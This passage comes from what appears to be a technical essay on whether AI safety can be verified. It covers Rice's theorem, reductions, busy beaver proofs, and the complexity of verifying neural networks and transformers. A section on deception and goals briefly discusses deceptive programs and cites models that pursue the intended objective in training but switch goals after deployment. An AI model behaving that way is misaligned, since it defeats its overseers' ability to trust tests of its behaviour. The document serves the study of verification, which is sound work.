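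Gumbau Mezquita argues, on the contrary, that the properties relevant to alignment are "precisely semantic" because safety concerns what a system does, not its source code. But in ordinary language, what a bus does includes how soon it brakes, and Rice's theorem ignores time. Counting timing as behaviour is not enough to extend the theorem, because the proof requires a program that behaves exactly like g if T stops. That program has to finish simulating T first, so its outputs arrive later than g's.

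### Reductions without Rice's theorem

Fox is right that Rice's theorem does not settle these cases, but a direct reduction often can. For containment, we can build a machine that simulates T on x in private memory. If T stops, the machine writes the secret on its tape, erases it and loops forever. The machine outputs nothing whether or not T stops, so Rice's theorem cannot separate the leaking machines from the others. But the machine is contained if and only if T runs forever, so containment is undecidable on Fox's definition, provided that the simulation itself leaks nothing. Fox also counts it as a leak if a machine spells out the secret through its movements along the tape, so the simulation would have to move in a fixed pattern that doesn't depend on T, and simulations that do this exist.

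A similar reduction works for morality with a time limit. It starts with a moral machine that has a little time to spare and changes it so that, on an input of length n, it first simulates T on x for n steps. If T has stopped by then, the machine does the worst thing it can; otherwise, it acts as before. The new machine is almost as fast as the old one and is moral if and only if T runs forever. This assumes that a slightly slower machine can still be moral, and that a machine that acts terribly on every input beyond a certain length is not. The reduction also covers intelligence if the machine produces nonsense instead of acting terribly.

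A definition of intelligence could avoid this result by considering only finitely many inputs. Suppose a machine counts as intelligent if it answers each of a million fixed exam questions correctly within a minute. An algorithm can decide this by giving the machine the exam. The property is decidable because the exam is finite and each answer has a time limit. However, a machine could pass the exam and still produce nonsense on a question outside it.

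Fox recommends requiring an AI to have at least one non-behavioural trait, so that Rice's theorem no longer applies. Whether this helps depends on the trait. An algorithm can check whether a program's code "contains no instruction that can emit anything", and a program with this property never emits the forbidden string. Being harmless and having an even number of states is also a non-behavioural trait. But one can always make the number of states even by adding an idle state, so this trait is as hard to decide as harmlessness.

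### Fox's own undecidability proofs

Fox agrees that non-behavioural properties can be undecidable and offers a proof using the set of machines that have n states and halt on every input. Fox assumes that this set is decidable for every n, and infers that a single machine H can decide, for any machine, input and n, whether the machine has n states and halts on that input. Giving H the machine's actual number of states would then solve the halting problem.

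The inference to H is invalid. If the set is decidable for each n, there is an algorithm for each number of states, but there need not be a single algorithm that works for every n. If the tape symbols come from a fixed finite set, there are only finitely many machines with n states, apart from differences in naming. A finite table can list which of them stop on every input, so each set is decidable, even if nobody knows how to compile the table. The halting problem remains undecidable because no algorithm can produce the right table for every n.

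Fox's definition of a Turing machine allows any finite number of tape symbols, so there are infinitely many machines with n states. This makes the example correct, although the proof still fails. Claude Shannon showed in 1956 that a machine with two working states can simulate any other machine if it has enough symbols, so the set is undecidable for some fixed number of states.

Another gap in the proof is that the trait concerns stopping on every input, while H's output covers only one. This gap is easier to repair, because one can build a machine that ignores its own input, as the wrapper does, and runs the original machine on the chosen input.

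Fox is right that some non-behavioural traits are undecidable, and a simpler example proves it. One such trait is "has an even number of states and stops on every input". For any T and x, we can build a machine that ignores its input and simulates T on x, adding an idle state if the number of states is odd. The machine has the trait if and only if T stops on x. A single algorithm carries out this construction for every T and x, which avoids the problem with H.

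Fox also gives a general test for undecidability. The test splits the machines that have a trait into a behavioural part and a remainder. A machine belongs to the behavioural part if every machine with the same outputs also has the trait. The trait is undecidable if the behavioural part is non-empty and the remainder is finite and non-empty. The proof is sound. Removing finitely many machines from a decidable set leaves a decidable set, so a decider for the trait would give a decider for its behavioural part, which Rice's theorem rules out.

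Fox suggests using this test to prove that intelligence or morality is undecidable, but also conjectures that these traits have time limits. If they do, the test never applies. Every machine within the limit has a slower counterpart that gives the same outputs but exceeds the limit, so the behavioural part of the trait is empty. The direct reductions do not have this problem.

### Deception and goals

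Whether deception is behavioural depends on its definition. If a program deceives whenever it outputs a statement from a fixed list of falsehoods, deception is behavioural and Rice's theorem applies. But people usually mean that a deceiver has some grasp of the truth and states something else. Suppose two programs receive a vault's records and always answer "no" when asked whether the vault is open. The first has that answer hard-coded. The second works out from the records whether the vault is open, then answers "no" even when it is. Their outputs are identical, but only the second is a plausible deceiver, so deception in this sense is not behavioural.

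Fox encounters a similar problem with intelligence, citing the philosopher John Searle's question of whether a program that converses fluently in Chinese also understands it. If understanding depends on what happens inside the program, a list of its outputs cannot show whether it understands. Deception can still be undecidable when it is defined by a program's internal workings. A program can simulate T on x and then run a deceptive program only if T stops, so it eventually deceives if and only if T stops. This assumes that the simulation itself does not count as deception.

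The same distinction applies to goals. Melo and colleagues describe models that carry out the intended objective during training and switch to another after deployment. If having a goal means acting a certain way on all possible inputs, including those not seen in training, it is a behavioural property and Rice's theorem covers it. If a goal is represented inside the program, two programs with identical outputs may have different goals, or one may have a goal and the other none. For example, one chess program might score each position and choose the move with the best score, while another looks up the same moves in a table.

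If programmers always write a program's goal on a labelled line of its code, an algorithm can read the goal from that line. Rice's theorem does not settle whether researchers can find anything comparable in a trained neural network, which depends on how such networks represent goals. But even with a labelled line, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will ever adopt a given goal, because a program can simulate a Turing machine T and change the line to that goal if T halts.

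## From all programs to one program

The undecidability theorems concern a single algorithm that must be right about every member of an infinite set. A company that wants to release one AI system has a narrower task, and the debate about verification often runs together three questions:

1. Is an arbitrary program safe?
2. Will one fixed program do harm on an arbitrary input?
3. Is one fixed program safe on every input?

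The wrapper reduction shows that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program is safe. When the program is fixed and only the input varies, whether an algorithm can decide safety depends on the program. HaltHarm is a universal machine that does harm whenever the machine it simulates halts, so no algorithm can predict for every input whether it will do harm. A universal machine that only prints "done" when a simulation ends is harmless on every input, so its safety is easy to predict.

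Deciding whether HaltHarm is safe on *every* input is much easier than predicting its individual runs. Giving it a machine that halts on its first step shows that it is unsafe. But a program's safety can also be hard to decide even when all its runs are the same. The wrapper around the 744-state Riemann machine ignores its input, yet nobody knew whether it was safe until November 2026.

Whether one fixed program is safe on every input is trivially decidable. Of two algorithms, one that always prints "safe" and one that always prints "unsafe", one must be right about the program. Decidability requires only that a correct algorithm exists, not that anyone knows which one it is. In 2016 the algorithm that prints "safe" was already a correct decider for the Riemann wrapper, but nobody could have justified relying on it. The same holds for any finite collection of programs. For a company with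 1,000 products, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible lists of verdicts, and an algorithm that prints the correct list exists.

The undecidability of safety therefore does not prevent the company from verifying one product. Whether that product is safe is a trivially decidable question, but the company still needs evidence to answer it. Whether that evidence can be a proof depends on whether one exists from axioms that people accept, how long it is and whether anyone can find it.

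### Verifying only the systems one builds

Developers can reply that they need only verify the systems they build, which was also the main point of the Cambridge response. Every sound verifier fails to certify infinitely many safe programs, but developers can write a program and its safety proof together, and choose another design if they can't prove the first one safe.

The reply is even stronger if harm is a recognisable act, such as emitting a forbidden string. Let p be any safe program, and let p′ be p with an added check that blocks the string before it is sent. Since p never emits the string, the check never blocks anything, and p′ has the same outputs as p, slightly later. Yet anyone can prove that p′ is safe by reading the check, without knowing anything about p.

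Adding the check works even for the program that searches for a proof of its own safety in a system F, because F can prove the modified program safe. So for every safe program there is a provably safe one with the same outputs. F may be unable to certify a particular program text, but it can certify another program with the same capability.

A check of this kind can only stop a program from doing something. It cannot supply an answer that the program never gives. If a program must give an approved answer on every input, requiring a proof that it does so rules out some tasks that programs can perform. Suppose the approved answers are 0 and 1. An algorithm can search through the proofs in a sound system F and list every program that F proves to answer 0 or 1 on every input. Let d be a program that, on input n, runs the nth program on this list on n and gives the other answer. Every listed program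 always answers, so d does too. But d disagrees with the nth program on input n, so no program on the list has the same outputs as d. Therefore, no program that F proves always answers 0 or 1 can perform d's task. The task is artificial, and the argument does not show that any useful task is ruled out in this way.

### Single programs that set theory cannot certify

In May 2016 Stefan O'Rear built a 748-state Turing machine that generates all the proofs in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF) one after another and stops if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem ZF cannot prove that it does. A regulator who accepted only proofs in ZF could never approve a wrapper around the machine, although the wrapper is one fixed, safe program that ignores its input.

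Before such machines were built, it was unclear how many states a program needed for its behavior to be independent of set theory. Yedidia and Aaronson, in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, asked whether the threshold was about 10, closer to a million or even higher. According to bbchallenge, their 7,910-state machine relies on a result by the logician Harvey Friedman that has no published proof. O'Rear's design instead searches directly for contradictions in set theory.

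Johannes Riebel lowered the record to 745 states in a 2023 bachelor's thesis, and Andrew Wade lowered it to 432 in August 2025. It fell four more times in eleven days in October 2026, ending with Vladimir Reshetnikov's 215 states, two days after Elliot Glazer's 230. ChatGPT helped to find two of the machines, and Claude helped to formalise the last three. The threshold is at least six states, because mathematicians have settled every machine with five or fewer by methods that ZF can express. Aaronson had conjectured that 20 states were enough. In a comment under his later post *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, he said he had "no idea" where the threshold lies but thought that any earlier guess should come down.

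A statement is unprovable only relative to a set of axioms. With the added axiom that ZF is consistent, one can prove that O'Rear's machine never stops. One could even add "this program is safe" as an axiom for any safe program and get a sound system that proves it, but this would convince nobody who had doubts. A useful proof needs axioms that people have reason to believe. The axiom for O'Rear's machine qualifies, because anyone who would trust a safety certificate written in ZF already assumes that ZF is consistent, and therefore that this machine never stops.

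Proof length is a more practical obstacle. Even for programs that F can prove safe, no computable formula can take a program's length and give an upper limit on the length of its shortest safety proof. If there were such a formula, an algorithm A could determine whether F proves a program safe by checking every possible proof up to the limit. Let q be a program that runs A on q's own text, does harm if the output is "provable", and stops harmlessly if it is "not provable". If the output is "provable", F has proved that a harmful program is safe, which a sound system cannot do. If it is "not provable", q stops harmlessly after finitely many steps, and a step-by-step record of the run can be turned into a proof in F that q is safe, so A is wrong. A short program can therefore be provably safe even though its shortest proof is too long for anyone to write down.

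### The fifth busy beaver value

The most thorough attempt to work out which programs halt, one at a time, comes from a mathematical game. In 1962 Tibor Radó asked for the largest number of steps, S(n), that a Turing machine with n states and two symbols can take on a blank tape if it eventually halts. No algorithm can compute S(n) for every n, because it could then be used to tell whether any such machine halts on a blank tape, by checking whether the machine is still running after S(n) steps.

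Each single value, by contrast, depends on a finite number of machines, each running on one input. For large n, the value can still be impossible to prove. As Blanchard and colleagues note, ZF cannot prove the value of S(748). If ZF could prove that S(748) is N, it could also prove that O'Rear's machine runs forever, by showing that the machine is still running after N steps.

Predictions about whether S(n) can be determined for small n have a poor record. In 1963 Radó called the four-state case "entirely hopeless at present". Allen Brady published the answer, S(4) = 107, in 1983. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps, and in 1990 Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove this to be the maximum. Alfonseca and colleagues later cited unsolved machines of this kind as a sign of how hard it is to predict what programs will do.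 In 2024 an online collaboration proved that S(5) = 47,176,870, and the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, checked the whole proof.

There are 16,679,880,978,201 possible rule tables for five states and two symbols. To shorten the list, the proof builds the machines rule by rule. It starts with an empty table, runs the machine until it reaches a missing rule, and creates a new machine for each way of filling the gap. Tables that differ only in rules the machine never uses count as one machine, as do tables that differ only in the names of their states. This leaves 181,385,789 machines.

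The collaboration did most of the work with programs it calls deciders. A decider examines a machine and always finishes with the output "halts", "never halts" or "unknown". Every sound decider must answer "unknown" for some machines, so the collaboration wrote many deciders, each suited to one kind of endless behaviour, and passed the machines each one left unsettled to the next.

*Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) describes several easy-to-follow methods for proving that a machine never halts. One looks for a repeated configuration, meaning the same state, position and tape contents. Another looks for a pattern that repeats while drifting along the tape. A third works backwards from the point at which the machine would halt. One machine's behaviour looks extremely complex over its first 10,000 steps, and simulation alone would not show that it never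 halts. Working backwards shows that no run of more than three steps can end in halting, and the machine has already run for longer than that.

Most of the other deciders in the final proof look for a set of configurations that contains the starting configuration and no halting configuration, and that the machine cannot leave by taking a step from any configuration in it. A machine with such a set can never halt. Finding a suitable set may take a long search, but checking one is routine, so for 40 machines the collaboration found the sets separately and wrote them into the Coq proof as certificates.

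| Method | Five-state machines settled |
|---|---|
| Running the machine for a limited time and looking for loops | 175,373,810 |
| Building a set of configurations that the machine never leaves | 6,011,719 |
| Checking a ready-made certificate for such a set | 40 |
| Running the machine for up to 47,176,870 steps | 183 |
| Reusing the proof for a nearly identical machine | 24 |
| Writing an individual proof | 13 |

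The 13 machines that needed individual proofs all run forever. One of them eventually repeats a pattern, but only after about 5.4 × 10⁵¹ steps of apparent chaos, and each repetition takes more than eight billion steps. Another keeps two counters, with numbers represented as sums of Fibonacci numbers, and would halt if the counters ever got out of sync. The proof for the last machine to be solved took nearly 7,000 lines of Coq. Georgi Georgiev had identified all 13 in 2003, some as unsolved and others as easy to prove by hand.

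Machine-checking reduced how much a reader has to take on trust. In the proof for four states, Brady examined the last remaining machines on "voluminous printouts" and judged that they never stop. The Coq proof confirmed Brady's result. To trust the five-state result, a reader who trusts Coq needs to check only a 121-line file containing the definitions and the theorem statement.

The collaboration could not swap an awkward machine for a simpler design, as developers can, because it had to settle every machine in the enumeration. Nobody had designed these machines, and Blanchard and colleagues liken them to deep-sea life that people find only by exploring. The collaboration settled every one, which is good evidence that undecidability is a poor guide to whether people can settle a particular program. The time this took is less encouraging, since each machine has a table of only ten rules,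 and four decades passed between the proofs for four and five states.

### Six states

With six states, the enumeration grows to about 33 billion machines. When Blanchard and colleagues wrote their paper, deciders and about 2,000 individual proofs had settled all but roughly 1,214 of them. They followed tradition in predicting that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6). BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* still listed it as unsolved in November 2026.

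The best-known open machine is Antihydra, which members of the collaboration identified in June 2024. Whether it halts is equivalent to a question about a sequence of whole numbers that starts at 8. Each even number x is followed by 3x/2 and each odd number x by (3x − 1)/2, so the sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60. Antihydra halts if at some point the sequence has contained more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Mathematicians expect this question to be hard because the rule resembles the one in the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and tripling odd ones and adding 1.

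Almost nobody doubts that Antihydra runs forever. If one treats odd and even numbers as equally likely, the even numbers soon build up a lead that the odd ones have practically no chance of overcoming. Blanchard and colleagues put the chance that Antihydra ever halts at about one in a number with 224 million digits. If that estimate is right, it is as good as a proof for most practical purposes. But the estimate treats a fixed sequence as random, and the same kind of reasoning has given a probability of 1 that some machines halt when they provably never do. For another six-state machine, the estimated chance of running forever is 3 in 5, which is too uncertain to support a conclusion either way.

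In October 2026 researchers from Google DeepMind and the University of Cambridge applied an AI system based on the language model Gemini to the six-state machines. *At the Limits of Computability* (2026) describes how the system simulates a machine, looks for patterns in the results, turns them into short arithmetic rules and proves in Lean that the rules describe the machine correctly. Darth Sahara (2026), in *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин*, reports that it found and proved such rules for 11 machines with no previously documented analysis. For another 15 machines that people had already studied, it found similar proofs or faster ways to simulate them.

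The rules for the 11 machines condense many steps of computation into one, but, as with Antihydra, it is still unknown whether applying them repeatedly ever leads to a halt. Someone can therefore have an exact, machine-checked description of how a program works and still not know whether it will ever stop.

### The Riemann machine

The 744-state Riemann machine was in the same position for ten years. Aaronson presented it in *Three announcements* as joint work with O'Rear and the mathematician Yuri Matiyasevich. Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis settled whether the machine halts in November 2026.

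The proof is a Lean library of 17 million lines. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the day after its release. The communities confirmed that Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library, states the hypothesis correctly, and used two independent tools to compare that statement with the theorem Alpöge had proved. Dozens of people compiled the library. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved never to accept a false proof.

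Mathematicians had looked for a proof since the nineteenth century, but checking the proof took about a day. A regulator would therefore do better to ask developers for proofs than to look for them itself. The length of the proof is less encouraging, since it took 17 million lines to settle a 744-state program that would fit on a few dozen pages. A shorter proof may exist.

To conclude that the wrapper around the machine is safe, we must also know that the machine's 744 states really do test the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean proof covers only the hypothesis, and the machine's states came from a compiler called Not-Quite-Laconic. For the 25-state Goldbach machine, someone has checked the corresponding step in Lean. Developers face the same gap whenever they prove a theorem about a model of their software instead of the software that will run. The guarantees for the two proof checkers are also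 relative to set theory, so even this unusually well-checked result assumes the kind of consistency that O'Rear's machine tests.

### How common hard cases are

Hard machines are rare in the busy beaver enumerations. About one in 14 million five-state machines needed an individual proof, and about one in 27 million six-state machines was still open when Blanchard and colleagues counted. One could hope that hard cases are rare enough in general for verifiers to ignore them.

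In *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (2006), Joel David Hamkins and Alexei Miasnikov proved a theorem that appears to support this hope. Their machines have a tape with a left end, and a machine that moves off that end breaks down without halting. Suppose we pick a machine with n states at random and start it at the left end. Until it repeats a state, every rule it uses is new, so its moves left and right are like tosses of a fair coin. A walk that follows coin tosses will eventually fall off the end with probability 1. When n is large, the machine will probably fall off before it repeats a state.

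An algorithm can therefore run each machine until it falls off the end of its tape, halts or repeats a state, and give up only if a state repeats first. As n grows, the share of machines that the algorithm settles approaches 100%. But it settles nearly all of them because they fall off the tape almost at once, before computing anything of interest. The proof doesn't work if the tape is endless in both directions, because then there is no end to fall off.

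In *On the strongly generic undecidability of the halting problem* (2007), Alexander Rybalov found a limit that also applies to other kinds of machine. If an algorithm for the halting problem is never wrong, the share of n-state machines it leaves unsettled cannot shrink exponentially as n grows. Any machine M with k states can be turned into a larger n-state machine by copying its rules into the first k states and filling in the remaining states in any way. The result behaves exactly like M because it never reaches the added states. There are 4(n + 1) possible entries for each rule, and copying M fixes 2k rules, so these copies make up 1/(4n + 4)²ᵏ of all n-state machines. If the unsettled share shrank exponentially, it would eventually be smaller than the share of copies, and the algorithm would have to settle at least one copy of M. We could then find out whether M halts by trying the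 algorithm on larger and larger copies. Since M could be any machine, this would solve the halting problem.

In some programming languages, the hard cases do not become rare as programs get longer. Suppose that programs are strings of 0s and 1s, and that the computer ignores everything after a marker that ends the program. The strings that begin with a given program of k digits, including its marker, then make up 1/2ᵏ of all strings of any greater length. If the share of strings that a never-wrong algorithm left unsettled shrank toward zero as strings got longer, the algorithm would settle some extension of every program, and we could again solve the halting problem by searching for that extension. So the unsettled share stays above some fixed fraction, however long the strings are. We cannot tell from this argument how large that fraction is, and it may be tiny.

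So how common hard programs are depends on how one counts programs, and none of these methods resembles how people choose software. A random machine usually loops or breaks down, whereas people keep programs that do something useful, including programs that search for solutions to unsolved problems. Most hard cases in this section came from number theory or logic, and people built several of them on purpose. Antihydra is an exception, since nobody designed it and it turned up in an exhaustive list of very small programs.

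### One AI in an open-ended world

The LessWrong exchange about Bistagne's theorem centered on the difference between arbitrary agents and one agent that a developer designs. But a single AI system may face endless new situations, and if its input can contain arbitrary programs, verifying that system may seem as hard as verifying arbitrary agents.

Undecidability can return even when the program is fixed, if the question covers every input. For example, an AI assistant might run any script it receives by email and transfer money to the sender if the script finishes. The assistant never changes, but predicting for every email whether it will make the transfer would solve the halting problem. A filter that had to let through exactly the emails that cause no transfer would have to solve an undecidable problem, just like the controller in the containment paper.

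But if the developers want an assistant that never makes such a transfer, the unpredictable scripts do not matter. One email with a short script that triggers a transfer is enough to show that this assistant fails the requirement. If they change the assistant so that no script can trigger a transfer, they can prove it safe without predicting what any script will do.

If any program is safe on all inputs, the answer to "will it do harm on this input?" is always "no", and an algorithm that always prints "no" decides the question. So predicting harm from the input can be undecidable only for a program that does harm on at least one input, however open-ended the world that supplies those inputs. Proving that a program is safe on all inputs may still be hard or, from given axioms, impossible, as it is for the wrapper around O'Rear's machine. But that wrapper ignores its input, so the difficulty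 comes from the program rather than the world.

The difficulty matters more for systems that nobody expects to be safe on every input. An AI that recommends drug doses will do harm if someone enters the wrong patient's weight, and a system that carries out instructions can carry out bad ones. The developers of such a system have to describe the inputs on which it must be safe, or screen inputs as they arrive. If whether an input is harmful depends on the result of an arbitrary program, no screen can block all the harmful inputs and let through all the harmless ones. A screen could still block every harmful script sent by email by rejecting all emails with scripts attached, but it would also reject many harmless emails.

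## Do the proofs apply to real AI systems?

The theorems about arbitrary programs assume unlimited memory and time, which a neural network on a real computer does not have. The proofs therefore apply to it only if this difference does not affect the conclusion, or if a finite version of the argument can replace them.

### Checking every input

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list. Its context length is the number of tokens it can process at once. Suppose the list has 50,000 tokens, the context length is 1,000, and a conversation ends when the context is full. There are then 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹, possible full conversations. A verifier can run the model on each one and check whether it ever outputs the forbidden string.

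This procedure always finishes and works for every model with a fixed context length, so the never-harm property is decidable for all of them. For a single product, decidability meant only that a correct algorithm exists, but here we know the algorithm. With a small change, it also works for a model that drops its oldest token to make room for each new one and so can run forever. The context can still hold only about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ different token sequences, so the verifier can list the ones the model can reach until it finds no new ones. The wrapper reduction fails for these models because, like the controllers that shut down after a million steps, they cannot simulate every Turing machine.

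Nobody will ever finish checking every possible conversation. For a context of a million tokens, the number of possible conversations has about 4.7 million digits. If each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe had tested a billion billion conversations per second since the Big Bang, together they would have tested fewer than 10¹¹⁶.

Randomness can make the question trivial. Language models usually pick each token at random, using probabilities from a formula called softmax. In exact arithmetic, softmax gives every token in the model's vocabulary some chance of being picked. A model that picks tokens this way can emit any string, so it lacks the never-harm property however well its developers trained it. The property is worth checking only if the system always picks the most likely token or rules out unlikely ones. Otherwise, a limit on the probability of harm is a more sensible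 requirement.

A time limit also makes harm decidable for programs in general, but deciding it can still be slow. Suppose a verifier V always determines correctly whether a program does harm within t steps. As in the earlier proofs, one can use V to build a program that runs V on itself and then does the opposite of what V predicts. If V needed far fewer than t steps to check this program, the program would have time to make the prediction false. So for some programs, V must take about as long as running them for t steps. This argument applies to neural networks only if they can run V.

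### When a language model counts as Turing-complete

A system is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. Most language models are transformers, networks that use a mechanism called attention to combine information from different positions in the text. A single pass through a transformer does a limited amount of computation, so proofs of Turing-completeness rely on running the model repeatedly. Either the model can write out any number of reasoning steps and read them back, or an outside program calls it in a loop and stores the results in external memory.

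A system with a fixed total number of bits has only finitely many states, so each proof has to leave something unlimited. Agarwal cites several of these proofs. A 2021 proof by Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic gives the network numbers of unlimited precision. A 2024 proof by Merrill and Sabharwal lets the precision grow slowly with the length of the text and allows as many reasoning steps as the simulated machine needs. A 2025 proof by Li and Wang fixes the precision but lets the context grow with the simulated machine's memory. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) uses the rounding that limited precision causes. It sets the attention scores so far apart that all the weights but one round to zero, so attention selects exactly one position.

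Agarwal concedes that deployed language models, with fixed contexts and limited precision, are not Turing-complete in the sense that Rice's theorem requires.

External memory brings the idealisation closer to practice. In 2023 Dale Schuurmans showed that a trained model, Google's Flan-U-PaLM, can simulate a universal Turing machine if a simple program runs it in a loop and gives it a memory to read and write. The model stays fixed, and only the memory has to be unlimited. AI agents that keep notes in files resemble this arrangement. Their storage is finite, but computer scientists treat laptops as Turing machines despite the same limit, because a laptop has far too many possible states to list.

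This is a good reason to take the undecidability theorems seriously for agents. But the theorems then apply to agents as they do to other programs. They rule out a single verifier that works for all agents, but still allow a proof about a particular agent.

### A Turing machine inside a language model

An online essay, *The hard problem of hard alignment* (2023), applies the halting problem to language models. It supposes an oracle that can tell whether a given model, on a given input, will ever output a sentence advocating violence. It describes a language model that simulates a Turing machine T on an input x, writes a harmless sentence about each step, and advocates violence if T halts. As in the wrapper proof, the oracle would solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist. The essay concludes that even this simple form of alignment is mathematically impossible.

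The reduction is valid if "language model" means any program that reads and writes text. But the model it produces is a wrapper program that prints sentences, not a trained network. The essay calls this program "fairly trivial" and says that modifying a real model to do the same would be harder. The program also needs unlimited room for T's tape, so no model with a fixed context could replace it. Proving the result for trained models would require a computable way to turn every T and x into a training run, and a proof that the finished model advocates violence if and only if T halts. A single error in a simulation of a billion steps could break that equivalence.

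One could instead leave a trained model unchanged, give it external memory as Schuurmans did, and put T and x in the prompt. Like HaltHarm, that system would be unpredictable in general but easy to prove unsafe. Its developers could make it safe by blocking sentences that advocate violence, if a filter can recognise them. The essay refutes the possibility of perfect alignment, but it calls that goal a "straw man" because most researchers aim only to make bad behaviour unlikely.

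### Polynomial-time reductions

For finite systems, the more useful question is how much time or memory a verifier needs. Reductions can help answer it if they are fast to compute. A polynomial-time reduction from problem A to problem B is a many-one reduction f that an algorithm can compute in at most a polynomial number of steps, such as n³ + 10, where n is the length of the input. Writing each symbol takes a step, so the length of f(x) has a polynomial limit too. If B has a polynomial-time algorithm, we can decide A in polynomial time by computing f(x) and running that algorithm on it.

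The limit on size is essential because without it, f could turn a logical formula with 100 variables into a network with a separate unit for each of the 2¹⁰⁰ ways to set the variables. A verifier could then be fast relative to the size of the network and still need more than 10³⁰ steps.

NP is the class of decision problems whose "yes" cases have short certificates that a computer can check in polynomial time. In co-NP, the "no" cases have such certificates. The two classes are finite counterparts of RE and co-RE. Deciding whether a network can produce a forbidden output is typically in NP, because an input that produces one serves as the certificate. Deciding whether the network is safe is then in co-NP. Most computer scientists believe that NP-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithms, but nobody has proved this, and the question is known as the P versus NP problem.

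### A logical formula inside a neural network

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verification is NP-complete for networks of ReLU units. Verification here means determining whether any input in a given range produces an output in a forbidden range. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The proof reduces 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, to verification. 3-SAT is the problem of determining whether the variables in a formula made of clauses such as "x or not-y or z" can be set to true or false so that every clause holds.

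*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems that Edoardo Manino based on this idea. For a formula with v variables and c clauses, Manino's network has v inputs, one layer of c + 2v ReLU units and two outputs.

1. Each input x is a number from 0 to 1 and represents one variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false.
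2. For each clause, one unit computes ReLU(1 − s), where s is the sum of the clause's three terms and "not-x" counts as 1 − x. If the inputs are all 0 or 1, the result is 0 if the clause holds and 1 if it fails.
3. The first output is 1 minus the sum of these results, so it reaches 1 only if every clause holds.
4. For each variable, two more units compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(2x − 1). The first minus the second is 0 if x is 0 or 1, and positive for anything in between. The second output is the sum of these differences.
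5. The forbidden range is a first output of at least 1 together with a second output of at most 0.

The network can produce a forbidden output if and only if some setting of the variables satisfies the formula. Without the second output, fractional inputs could make an unsatisfiable formula look satisfiable. For example, the eight possible clauses on three variables cannot all hold at once, but if each variable is ½, then s is 1.5 in every clause and the first output is 1.

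The network is not much larger than the formula, so a fast verifier for all ReLU networks could be used to solve 3-SAT, and therefore every problem in NP, quickly. But Manino's networks are hand-built, like the wrapper, so the reduction does not show that trained networks are hard to verify. Manino's networks are also not hard to verify in practice. Manino generated 100 of them from random formulas with up to 100 variables, and four tools in the 2026 competition classified them all correctly.

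### A tiling inside a transformer

*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves a stronger result about a simplified transformer that uses unique hard attention. In ordinary attention, each position takes a weighted average of information from many positions. In unique hard attention, it takes information only from the highest-scoring position, and a fixed rule picks the leftmost or rightmost position if there is a tie. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (2023) defends this simplification partly on the grounds that real transformers often focus on very few positions.

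Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that determining whether a transformer accepts any text, of any length, is EXPSPACE-complete. If accepting represents doing harm, the problem is to determine whether the transformer can ever do harm. EXPSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that an algorithm can solve with exponential memory. Unlike NP-hardness, EXPSPACE-completeness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm without any unproved assumption.

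Their reduction starts from a tiling problem. Given a number N and a set of square tiles with coloured edges, can one fill a grid 2ᴺ columns wide and of any height so that touching edges match, the outer edges all have a certain colour, and a certain tile ends up in the final corner? The reduction builds a transformer that accepts exactly the correct tilings, written out row by row, with each tile's column number beside it in N binary digits. The transformer uses attention to make three kinds of check:

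- It finds the previous column number and checks that the count has gone up correctly.
- It finds the previous tile in the row and checks that the touching edges match.
- It finds the most recent tile with the same column number, which is in the previous row, and checks that the touching edges match.

The transformer stays small because it compares column numbers digit by digit, without storing a whole row. It accepts at least one text if and only if the tiling problem has a solution.

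The tiling problem is hard because its tiles can encode a Turing machine. Each row represents the machine's tape at one step, and the colours allow only legal steps from one row to the next. The wrapper program runs T, whereas this transformer takes a record of T's run as input and checks it. The problem is decidable because the tape in the record has only 2ᴺ squares.

Bergsträßer and colleagues construct transformers of size polynomial in N whose shortest accepted text is at least 2 to the power 2ᴺ tokens long. For N = 10, this is more than 10³⁰⁸ tokens. With any realistic context length, such a transformer would never accept anything and would therefore be safe, but the theorem applies to transformers with no limit on input length.

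A length limit makes verification easier. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) studies the problem of deciding whether a transformer with two attention layers and finite arithmetic avoids a given output on every input up to a given length. This problem is co-NP-complete. The paper also cites a result by Sälzer and colleagues that no algorithm can decide whether a two-layer softmax transformer accepts at least one input, when inputs can be any length and the transformer has no built-in information about word order.

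| System | What has no limit | Difficulty of verifying safety on every input |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU network | Nothing | co-NP-complete |
| Two-layer transformer with limited input length | Nothing | co-NP-complete |
| Transformer with unique hard attention | Input length | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Two-layer softmax transformer | Input length and numerical precision | Undecidable |
| Transformer in a loop with external memory | Memory and time | Undecidable |

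### Agarwal's two barriers

Agarwal concludes that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable (running in polynomial time) at once. The argument combines a "semantic barrier", based on results about computation, with a "statistical barrier", based on the limits of testing.

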